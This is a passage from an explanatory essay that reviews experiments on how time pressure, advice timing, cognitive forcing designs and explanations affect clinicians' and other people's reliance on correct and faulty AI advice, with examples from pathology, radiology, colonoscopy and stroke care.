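where s is the typical size of the surgeon's errors and m that of the software's (strictly, their standard deviations). If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If haste raises the surgeon's typical error from 10 points to 15 and leaves the software's at 10, the best weight rises to 0.69. A clinician in a hurry should therefore lean more on software that works as well as it did before. Greater reliance under time pressure is a problem if it goes beyond this, or if the clinician gets worse at telling good advice from bad.

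Whether to cut is a yes-or-no decision, so researchers who study such decisions count how often people switch to the software's answer.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

The best test of time pressure on medical specialists comes from pathology. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported the experiment, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analysed it further. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again, with estimates from a real AI model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

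The AI made the pathologists' estimates more accurate overall. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points when they did.

The average weight they gave the AI's figure rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. (The 2024 report gave 0.49 and 0.55.) These figures use a modified weight-of-advice formula, which divides the size of the change in the estimate by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. It matches the plain formula when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. But it also counts a move away from the advice as reliance, so the surgeon who went from 20% down to 15% would score 0.17 instead of −0.25.

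People seldom give the same estimate twice, and any random change between the two rounds raises the modified measure. Hurried estimates probably vary more, so some of the rise could be noise. A separate statistical model of how strongly the final answers followed the AI's figures showed a similar rise, from 0.41 to 0.48. This model doesn't isolate the AI's influence either, because a pathologist who ignored the AI and looked at the image afresh would still tend to land near its figure whenever both were close to the truth. A comparison group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of the change was due to the advice.

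Even at face value, the rise is small. If the first estimate is 30% and the advice is 50%, raising the weight on the advice from 0.48 to 0.54 moves the final estimate from 39.6% to 40.8%.

The rise may also have been sensible, because the countdown made the pathologists' unaided errors about 13% larger. If 0.48 was the best weight without a countdown, the formula above gives 0.54 as the best weight with one, which is the weight they gave the AI. The exact match is a coincidence of rounding and assumptions, and nobody has shown that 0.48 was the best weight. Still, the result doesn't establish that hurried pathologists trusted the AI more than they should have.

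### More harmful changes, or larger ones?

Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues used that threshold to count harmful changes of mind. They counted a change as harmful if the pathologist first placed the image on the correct side of 25%, the AI placed it on the wrong side, and the pathologist then switched to the wrong side too.

This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% each. Harmful changes were therefore no more frequent under time pressure, but they seemed to be larger, because the final estimates in these cases were wrong by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. The researchers did not test that difference for significance. A rough calculation that treats the 38 cases as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 21 points, so the difference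 could easily be due to chance.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong, so it understates how often pathologists who were initially right changed to a wrong answer when the AI's advice was wrong. The AI made pathologists' estimates more accurate on average, but it moved them from the wrong side of the threshold to the right side only 29 times, fewer than the 38 harmful changes. The same advice can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on which decision the estimate is for.

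Pathologists who were more experienced or more confident in their unaided estimates gave the AI's advice less weight. This protects them from bad advice but also means they benefit less from good advice.

### Two seconds to compare faces

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports a larger experiment, this one outside medicine, in which 129 American adults judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs stayed on screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

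The system improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points when participants had seen the faces for two seconds, and by about 12 when they had seen them for ten. Participants also changed their answers more often after the shorter view, in 17.7% of trials compared with 14.8%.

Participants had more reason to change their answers after a shorter look, because more of their first answers were wrong and so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. For every 100 wrong first answers, they changed their minds about 48 times after two seconds' viewing and 46 times after ten. Worse first answers can therefore explain most of the extra reliance on the system, without any change in how participants treated it.

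Hua and colleagues had also expected participants to accept more of the system's errors under pressure. When the system was wrong, its answer reduced participants' accuracy by 44% of its starting level in the two-second condition, 45% in the five-second condition and 31% in the ten-second condition. These differences were not statistically significant, but each person had only two such trials per condition, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect.

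The time limit applied only to viewing the faces. Participants could think for as long as they liked afterward, but they couldn't look again to check the system's answer. Their situation was closer to that of a surgeon who glimpsed a structure before blood covered it than to that of a specialist with a scan on the screen and a patient on the way to the treatment room. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, found no significant effects, perhaps because participants rarely needed help.

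### Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 participants solved puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they wished. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

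In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when it was accurate and 32% when it was faulty. Participants who consulted it followed its faulty answers about 80% of the time. Access also raised confidence by 12 percentage points, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The second experiment added time pressure. Of 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the others had no limit. The table compares the puzzle that each participant had to solve without the chatbot with the results of frequent users, who consulted it on at least two puzzles:

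| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, chatbot unavailable | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Frequent users, accurate chatbot | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users, faulty chatbot | 20.4% | 12.1% |

Accurate advice more than made up for the effect of haste. Frequent users with 30 seconds and an accurate chatbot did much better than people with unlimited time and no chatbot. Hurried people did far worse with faulty advice than with no advice. The time limit still lowered accuracy in every row, so the chatbot raised or lowered people's accuracy without removing the effect of the deadline.

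Time pressure did not make people consult the chatbot more (50% of puzzles with the limit, 54% without) or accept more of its faulty answers (72% with the limit, 75% without). But they followed fewer of its accurate answers with the limit (67%) than without it (80%). Hurried people may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the difference between this drop and the one for faulty answers was not statistically significant. Some may also have found the right answer but run out of time to enter it, and the researchers counted unfinished puzzles as wrong.

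If frequent users' accuracy after correct advice and after incorrect advice stayed the same however often the chatbot was right, they would beat the unaided score as long as it was right more than about 44% of the time without a time limit, or 35% with one. The threshold is lower under time pressure because unaided accuracy falls. But participants chose how often to use the chatbot, so frequent users may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their scores.

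Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over part of a task, as when someone uses a calculator while still working through the problem. A surgeon who looks up a risk estimate and then weighs it against the patient's wishes has handed over only a calculation, but one who accepts an AI's recommendation to operate without further thought has handed over the decision.

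The experiments provide less direct evidence of surrender than the term suggests. They recorded people's answers but didn't measure how much people thought. The faulty advice was also the answer that most people already find tempting. Someone who thought of ten cents, asked the chatbot and was told "ten cents" would count as following faulty advice, although the chatbot hadn't changed their mind. The drop from 46% to 32% in the first experiment is a better guide to the harm than the 80% acceptance rate because it compares results with and without the advice. The robotic-surgery experiment needed a group without overlays for the same reason. The experiments also used puzzles with one right answer and no patient, so they left out the training and responsibility that might make a doctor more careful.

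### Does haste increase automation bias?

None of these three experiments found that time pressure significantly increased how often people accepted wrong advice. They don't support the FDA's general statement that urgency increases automation bias, though the pathology and face-matching experiments were too small to rule out an increase. Rosbach and colleagues cite two earlier studies outside medicine with conflicting results, one finding that people depended more on automation under time pressure and the other that they depended on it less.

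Even so, time pressure can leave a patient worse off without increasing automation bias. If hurrying makes the clinician's own judgment less reliable, more of the result depends on the software. Suppose software for reading stroke scans is wrong about an unusual artery. A specialist with time to examine the scan might have recognised the artery before the alert arrived and had a correct opinion to defend, while a hurried specialist may not have formed an opinion yet. The pathology and face-matching experiments couldn't capture this well because they required everyone to answer before seeing the advice, whereas in practice the advice often comes first.

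### Physicians who received wrong advice

Experiments on physicians show the harm of wrong advice more clearly than the effects of haste. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 45%. The study did not measure accuracy without suggestions for comparison, so part of the gap could come from correct suggestions improving accuracy.

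By 2023, this was already strong evidence that expertise doesn't make radiologists immune to wrong suggestions. It does not show that AI makes mammography worse, because researchers measuring the effect of such suggestions have to supply many of them, whereas a good product gives few. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later randomised trial in the Swedish screening programme, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading.

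A model can also make systematic errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to judge from written cases whether patients' acute breathing failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. A clinician who noticed the pattern could have discounted the prediction.

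The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by about 11. At those rates, roughly four predictions from the standard model would make up for one from a biased model. The comparison with unaided answers makes this better evidence of harm than the mammography study, because it shows that the clinicians made fewer mistakes with no help than with a biased model.

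*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that erroneous AI advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Every physician in this randomised trial received a chatbot's diagnostic recommendations. One group, whose recommendations included some deliberate errors, made worse diagnoses. Because all the physicians had completed the training, the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm from those errors.

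The chatbot trial gave physicians 75 minutes for six cases, which is generous for an emergency department. None of these three studies assigned some physicians to work quickly and others to take their time. They show that wrong advice can mislead trained clinicians, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how much worse this gets when a patient is deteriorating overnight.

### Rejecting good advice

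Underreliance can be more common than overreliance but gets less attention, perhaps because a doctor's mistake looks ordinary when it comes from rejecting good advice. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden. Participants had to decide whether each photograph showed a normal eardrum, an acute middle ear infection, or fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. They diagnosed all the images unaided, then again with probabilities from a fictitious AI, which favoured the correct diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for 3.

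Accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but anyone who had simply accepted the AI's favoured diagnosis every time would have scored 86%. The researchers counted what happened when a participant's first diagnosis conflicted with the truth or the advice:

| First diagnosis and advice | Final diagnosis correct | Final diagnosis wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First wrong, advice correct | 784 | 746 |
| First correct, advice wrong | 148 | 174 |

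Participants failed to benefit from correct advice more than four times as often as wrong advice misled them, largely because the AI was right six times as often as it was wrong. When wrong advice contradicted a correct diagnosis, participants abandoned the diagnosis 54% of the time. They therefore relied on the AI too little overall, but too much when it was wrong.

Over all the images, the counts imply a final accuracy of 70%, but the paper reports 75% elsewhere. If 75% is right, the table has about 240 too many wrong final diagnoses for images that the AI diagnosed correctly. Even if all of these are among the 746 cases of rejected good advice, about 500 such cases would remain, nearly three times the number of harmful changes.

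Random inconsistency also contributed. In 284 cases, participants began with the correct diagnosis, received advice that agreed with it, and still ended with a wrong one. Since the advice was correct, it can't have misled them, so they had probably just changed their minds on a second look.

Experience partly protected doctors against wrong advice. On the three images where the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of experience and from 35% to 17% among students. Both groups lost about the same number of percentage points, but the experienced doctors kept a larger share of their correct answers. As with the obstetrics questions, participants working without help were less accurate on the images the AI got wrong (41%) than on the rest (67%).

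Hedman and colleagues displayed every image for 30 seconds in both rounds. Because nobody had longer, the study can't show the effect of this time limit.

In other studies, too, people using an AI system did worse than the system alone. In the face-matching experiment, participants knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time, yet they averaged 79% with its help. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The trial shows that giving doctors an accurate model doesn't automatically make them more accurate. Some physicians may have dismissed the model's good suggestions, while others may not have asked it the right questions.

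In the checking formula, the participants in the eardrum study caught about a quarter of the AI's errors (d) and overturned between 17% and 22% of its correct answers (f), depending on which of the paper's figures is right. The AI was 86% accurate, and their final answers were 11 to 15 percentage points less accurate than that. This doesn't show that doctors should accept every suggestion, because the AI was fictitious, with a chosen accuracy, and a real one might be right less often in a clinic than in its tests. But a hospital that counts only the wrong suggestions its staff accept will miss most of this loss.

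### Do long runs of similar tasks inflate overreliance?

Participants in these experiments often judge dozens of similar items in one sitting. They may get bored and start accepting whatever the software suggests. If so, the experiments would exaggerate how much surgeons and emergency doctors over-rely on AI, because these doctors usually face one patient's problem at a time.

In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested this objection. They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation with the help of an AI that was wrong on one of every five. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did them in ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart.

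People spent less time on each biography as the series went on, and they generally agreed with more of the AI's errors. In the single-session group, agreement with errors rose by about 13 percentage points from the first block of five to the last. This supports the objection, but participants were already accepting close to half of the errors in the early blocks, before boredom could explain much.

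Splitting the task into short sessions made no clear difference. If anything, overreliance was higher in the short-session group, though the half of that group that saw no explanations of the AI's answers became slightly less reliant over time. With so few participants, these patterns may be due to chance. The short sessions may also have failed to relieve boredom, because participants complained about how many there were. People might also accept more errors later in a series because they have come to trust the AI, which could happen over months in a hospital too.

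The objection applies to some of the other experiments more than to others. The face-matching task had 78 pairs and the eardrum study had 42 diagnoses, but Shaw and Nave gave each person only seven puzzles and still found that most people followed faulty advice. A long run of similar images is realistic for radiologists who read screening mammograms all morning, but not for surgeons. However, a surgeon who seldom sees a particular alert also has few chances to learn when it is wrong.

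### Working without AI after regular use

Relying on AI could also change how well doctors work without it. In 2025, Marcin Romańczyk and his colleagues in Poland published a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their software draws a green box around a possible growth. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before they began to use AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Rogelberg (2025), in *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse*, gives 28.4% as the rate with AI, but both figures describe doctors working without it.

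The study covered 1,443 patients. If about half of them had their colonoscopy in each period, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is roughly 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, although the true interval is wider because results from patients of the same doctor are not fully independent.

Romańczyk told Rogelberg that the result surprised the team and that they had collected no data on its causes. He suspects that the doctors had become used to looking for the green box and paid less attention to the bowel when no box appeared. He compares them to drivers who depend on Google Maps. If he is right, the doctors might have searched less thoroughly but still recognised an adenoma as well as before when they looked at one.

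The drop in the detection rate may have had nothing to do with AI. The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have affected the rate. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier and examined each patient more quickly. Even if AI use did contribute to the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. Doctors who normally work with software may concentrate less on days when it is off, and return to their earlier standard once they are used to working alone again.

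Even if AI caused the whole drop, patients could still benefit overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which similar software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that gained 14.4 percentage points in colonoscopies with the software and lost 6 in those without it would find adenomas in more patients if it used the software in at least 30% of procedures. This estimate is crude because it combines two studies from different hospitals, and much of the gain in the trial came from small adenomas, which may matter less.

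Researchers could separate the explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then having all of them work unaided. If those who had used AI did worse at first but caught up within a few days, they had probably changed how they searched. A deficit that lasted for months would point to a loss of skill. A few days of readjustment might be tolerable in a screening clinic, but a specialist whose stroke software fails at night has to read the next patient's scan unaided immediately.

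## Designs that make clinicians think before they accept advice

A hospital can choose when and how its stroke software shows results to the specialist. If the specialist has to read each scan before the result appears, he or she also practices reading unaided with every patient. Designs that make users reason before they accept the advice, or even see it, are called cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) brought the idea into research on AI advice, borrowing it from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose.

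| Design | Steps | Error it targets | Time it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge first | Clinician examines the case and records an answer, sees the advice, then keeps or changes the answer | Anchoring on the advice | A second look, mainly when the two disagree |
| Wait | Clinician opens the case, and the advice appears after a fixed delay | Accepting advice before looking at the case | Up to the whole delay |
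| Request | Clinician examines the case and asks for advice if unsure | Leaning on advice by habit | A few seconds, when the clinician asks |
| Evidence only | Software marks or measures findings, and the clinician draws the conclusion | Accepting a conclusion without weighing it | All the reasoning from finding to decision |
| Selective display | Software shows advice only when its confidence passes a threshold | Following weak guesses | None while it is silent |

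The blood-flow maps in the Gothenburg study gave specialists evidence without a conclusion, so they still had to decide who should have a thrombectomy. People imagining themselves as patients may prefer this kind of help. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, they rated a doctor's care as less trustworthy when the AI offered a diagnosis than when it only described findings. This doesn't show that doctors would decide better when the AI only describes findings.

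### The experiment with meals

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online participants photographs of meals. The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and swap it for a similar-tasting one with less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals and explained its suggestions. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to click for it, answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often participants found the right ingredient:

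| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing. Forcing reduced overreliance, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

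Forcing also barely improved overall accuracy. The figures imply that on meals where the AI was right, forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67%. Participants became more reluctant to follow any advice, good or bad. If these effects stayed the same with a better AI, forcing would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about four-fifths of the time. None of the three forcing designs was significantly better than the others, so the experiment doesn't help a hospital choose between them.

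Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) and trusted and liked them slightly less, though the differences in trust and liking were not significant. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people dislike the designs that protect them best. They base this partly on the finding that participants who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong, but this could simply mean that people follow systems they trust.

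The researchers also measured participants' need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and concluded that forcing mainly helped those who scored high on it. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the high-scoring group and from 3% to 6% in the low-scoring group, where the change was not significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the high-scoring group and from 9% to 26% in the low-scoring group. The difference in benefit between the groups therefore depends heavily on which part of the task is measured.

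### Should the clinician or the software go first?

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether the timing of AI advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own findings.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its results from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. The extra agreement barely improved accuracy, which was 91% with the AI first and 90% with the radiologist first, although the AI itself was 94% accurate. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so judging first did not clearly take longer.

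Judging first may have taken no longer partly because the radiologists seldom reconsidered. Those who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and kept their own answer in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed.

For findings on which radiologists usually agree, Fogliato and colleagues reported accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. Showing the AI's advice first raised accuracy by two percentage points when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and lowered it by four when the AI was wrong (62% against 66%). At those rates, showing the advice first produces more correct answers if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. That threshold is unreliable because the differences are small and the groups were tiny. But to choose the order, a hospital still needs to know how accurate its software is and whether a missed finding does more harm than a false one.

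A randomised trial with doctors also slightly favoured the AI going first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to work through in an hour. A customised version of GPT-4 made its own analysis, then compared the two opinions, noting points of disagreement and critiquing each diagnosis. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance. With conventional resources alone, they scored 75%.

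The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most. It also took about a minute less per case (631 seconds against 688), though this difference was not statistically significant. Both groups took roughly ten minutes per case, which is more suitable for a ward round than for an emergency like that of the woman with the stroke.

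Asking the doctor to go first caused a problem in the trial. Participants pasted their answers into the same conversation as the case, so the AI's supposedly independent analysis could draw on them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. Easy cases may explain some of the overlap, but the researchers matched the cases in the two groups, so copying is the more likely explanation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also found that a doctor's input can make the AI's answer better or worse. If the AI repeats a doctor's mistake, the doctor is worse off than with no second opinion, because the agreement looks like confirmation. Developers can prevent this by having the software store its analysis before it receives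 the doctor's.

Making their own judgment first did not protect doctors from failing software in a German experiment. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero.

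Participants' accuracy fell too, from 81% to 58%. In the last ten recordings, those who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The unaided answers of the group that judged first had not become significantly worse, but these participants had often started with the right answer and then changed it. Their confidence in their own judgment also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that they had noticed the AI getting worse.

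The researchers also deliberately paired each of the last ten recordings with the picture of a different sound, which may have confused participants apart from the bad advice. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a written first answer makes people defend it. The veterinary radiologists, with a median of nine years' experience, hardly ever gave up their answers, while almost half of the participants in the German experiment had no professional experience. Between these extremes, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that junior specialists who diagnosed first corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's suggestions. Recording an answer makes a doctor form an opinion, but how firmly the doctor holds it seems to depend on experience and on what the hospital has said about the software.

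### Puzzles against the clock

None of these experiments varied how much time people had. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) did, using a logic puzzle about treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, such as "migraine and thirst and bloating and low blood pressure call for tranquilizers". Some rules led to an intermediate symptom that another rule needed. Participants had to choose the medicine that accounted for the most symptoms. They scored one point for the best medicine, half a point for one that was valid but not the best, and nothing for a wrong one.

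The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also named the intermediate symptom behind its choice. Participants worked without the AI, saw its advice with the puzzle, saw its advice after giving a first answer, or got a random mixture of these three conditions.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Those under time pressure saw one clock counting down the session and another counting down 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned orange at ten seconds and red at zero, but participants could still answer after that. In the table, overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that participants accepted.

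| | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks | Seconds per alien, no clocks | Seconds per alien, clocks | Overreliance, no clocks | Overreliance, clocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

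Here time pressure significantly increased overreliance, but the increase was clear only when the advice appeared with the puzzle. The pathology and face-matching experiments may have found no such increase because everyone had to answer before seeing the advice. The result gives some support to the FDA's claim about urgency and automation bias, though the evidence still comes from outside medicine. The measure also counts accepting a second-best medicine to save time as overreliance, even though that can be sensible. In an earlier experiment, in which 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks, the increase was not significant. People who had worked in timed blocks kept up their pace when the clock was removed.

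Under time pressure, showing the advice immediately instead of after a first answer saved 14 seconds per alien and lowered accuracy by two percentage points, though the accuracy difference could be due to chance. At these average rates, someone working for 20 minutes would earn about 22 points with immediate advice and 17 by answering first. A doctor with a queue of patients is in a similar position, but for a single patient, answering first can be better. If the accuracy difference is real, the break-even rule, with the harm and delay values from the earlier examples, would justify four minutes of extra thought, far more than the 14 seconds that answering first adds.

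Swaroop and colleagues then split participants in half by how much they overrelied. People were fairly consistent, so their behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted the next ten. The half that overrelied less scored higher with advice than both unaided people and the AI alone. The other half did not significantly outperform both.

The best design under time pressure differed between the groups. On hard puzzles, people who overrelied more scored about 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer first. On easy puzzles, they did equally well either way but were faster with immediate advice. People who overrelied less gained nothing from answering first on the hard puzzles and lost time. A plausible reason is that they were already working through the rules and checking the recommendation, while the others skipped that work unless they had to answer first, though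 the researchers did not measure this directly. The comparison is also exploratory and includes only the participants who had the mixture of designs, about 23 in each group.

Much of this does not transfer to medicine. The puzzle, like the written cases in other experiments, left out the work of gathering information. The rules were new to everybody, so nobody could recognise the answer at a glance, as an experienced emergency doctor often can. Participants could verify the AI's explanation in seconds. The aliens' condition did not worsen while participants thought, and participants had no colleague to call.

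Matching the design to the person is particularly hard in a hospital. Swaroop and colleagues could score dozens of answers within minutes, and personality questionnaires did not reliably identify who would rely too much on the AI. But a stroke specialist may see only a few relevant alerts a week and learn much later, if at all, which were wrong. Matching the design to the case seems more practical. A hospital could ask every specialist to judge a scan before seeing the AI's result if the scan shows an old stroke or a metal clip, and show the result immediately for other scans.

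### Advice on request, or only when needed

Some clinicians already choose to consult AI only when they are unsure. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, a study of people who look for skin cancer, experienced clinicians said they used AI for a second opinion when they remained unsure. One said, "I only use it for things that I'm not sure about." This takes very little time, but it can't catch the mistakes of a clinician who is confident and wrong, such as a surgeon who has mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct and sees no reason to ask.

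Software can let clinicians think first and interrupt them only when it detects a possible error. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Arora and Singhal, 2025) describes one such tool, AI Consult, which checks clinicians' work at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with access to it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The evidence is encouraging, but OpenAI has an interest in the results and its staff co-wrote the paper, and these were primary care visits. The paper also reports that the results required active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool.

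People may give more weight to advice they see less often. In the alien experiment, participants without time pressure who got immediate advice on only some puzzles overrelied on it more than those who got it on all of them. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, and did not find it under time pressure. If it also occurs in hospitals, alerts that appear only at high confidence need to be reliable, because clinicians may overrely on them.

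A blank screen can mean that the stroke software found no blocked artery, could not reach a confident result, or never received the scan. A doctor may be reassured in all three cases. The screen should therefore distinguish "nothing found" from "no assessment", as Sturgeon does when it withholds a brain tumour classification.

### Explanations

Explanations often make all advice more persuasive, when they should help clinicians reject advice that rests on bad reasoning. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on acute breathing failure, pictures showing what had influenced the biased models did not remove the harm those models did. It also cites a study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

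A citation can also make physicians more likely to accept a model's advice, even when the advice is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 71% to 83%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% of the time with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the share who kept their own answer fell from 92% without a citation to 35% with one.

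Taken at face value, the citation gains 43 points when correct advice contradicts a physician's error and loses 57 when wrong advice contradicts a physician's correct answer. It helps overall if the first situation occurs at least 1.3 times as often as the second, a condition a good model easily meets. But answers with supporting citations probably differed from the rest in other ways, so the citation may not have caused the whole change.

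*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested how explanations, stakes and time limits affect people's use of AI advice. In the study, 302 people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice that was wrong half the time. Some people got no explanation. Others saw highlighted words that had influenced the AI, or a justification written by ChatGPT, which could have written an equally fluent one for the opposite answer. Everyone could earn 50 cents for a correct answer. In one condition they also lost 80 cents for an error, and in another they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the 50 cents.

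The results were mixed:

- Without extra pressure, ChatGPT's justifications helped people both to take correct advice and to reject wrong advice. Highlighted words made them less likely to take correct advice.
- The threat of losing money removed the benefit of the justifications. With highlighted words, it made people more willing to take correct advice and no worse at rejecting wrong advice.
- The time limit made people worse at both with either kind of explanation.

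People who could lose money spent 40% longer on their first answer, with little effect on accuracy. Those with the time limit rushed, taking about 20 of their 30 seconds. They also took less of the correct advice, so they seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. There were hints of this in the puzzle experiment by Shaw and Nave too. Haduong and Smith suggest that hurried people relied more on the AI, but that should have made them take more of the correct advice. Many of the differences were small, and in the statistical models neither pressure nor the type of explanation significantly predicted whether people took correct advice.

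Spotting fake reviews is nearly guesswork for most people, so participants had little knowledge to test an explanation against, but clinicians have more. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), senior clinicians spent extra time verifying and criticising the AI's reasoning, while junior ones used it to organise and speed up their own. The same explanation can therefore slow down senior clinicians and speed up junior ones, who may be less able to see what is wrong with it.

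For the woman with the stroke, the most useful explanation is probably for the software to mark the suspected blockage on the angiogram. The specialist can look at that spot and see whether the dye stops there. A paragraph of reasons would take longer to read and give the specialist less to check.

### Thinking before the patient arrives

The designs described so far all make clinicians think while the patient waits. A team can instead do some of that thinking months earlier. The team meets to debate thresholds, exceptions and stopping rules, then writes down the result and rehearses it, so that staff act at once when a patient arrives. If ten people meet for two hours and the hospital treats 400 suspected strokes a year, the meeting takes three minutes of staff time per patient and doesn't delay treatment.

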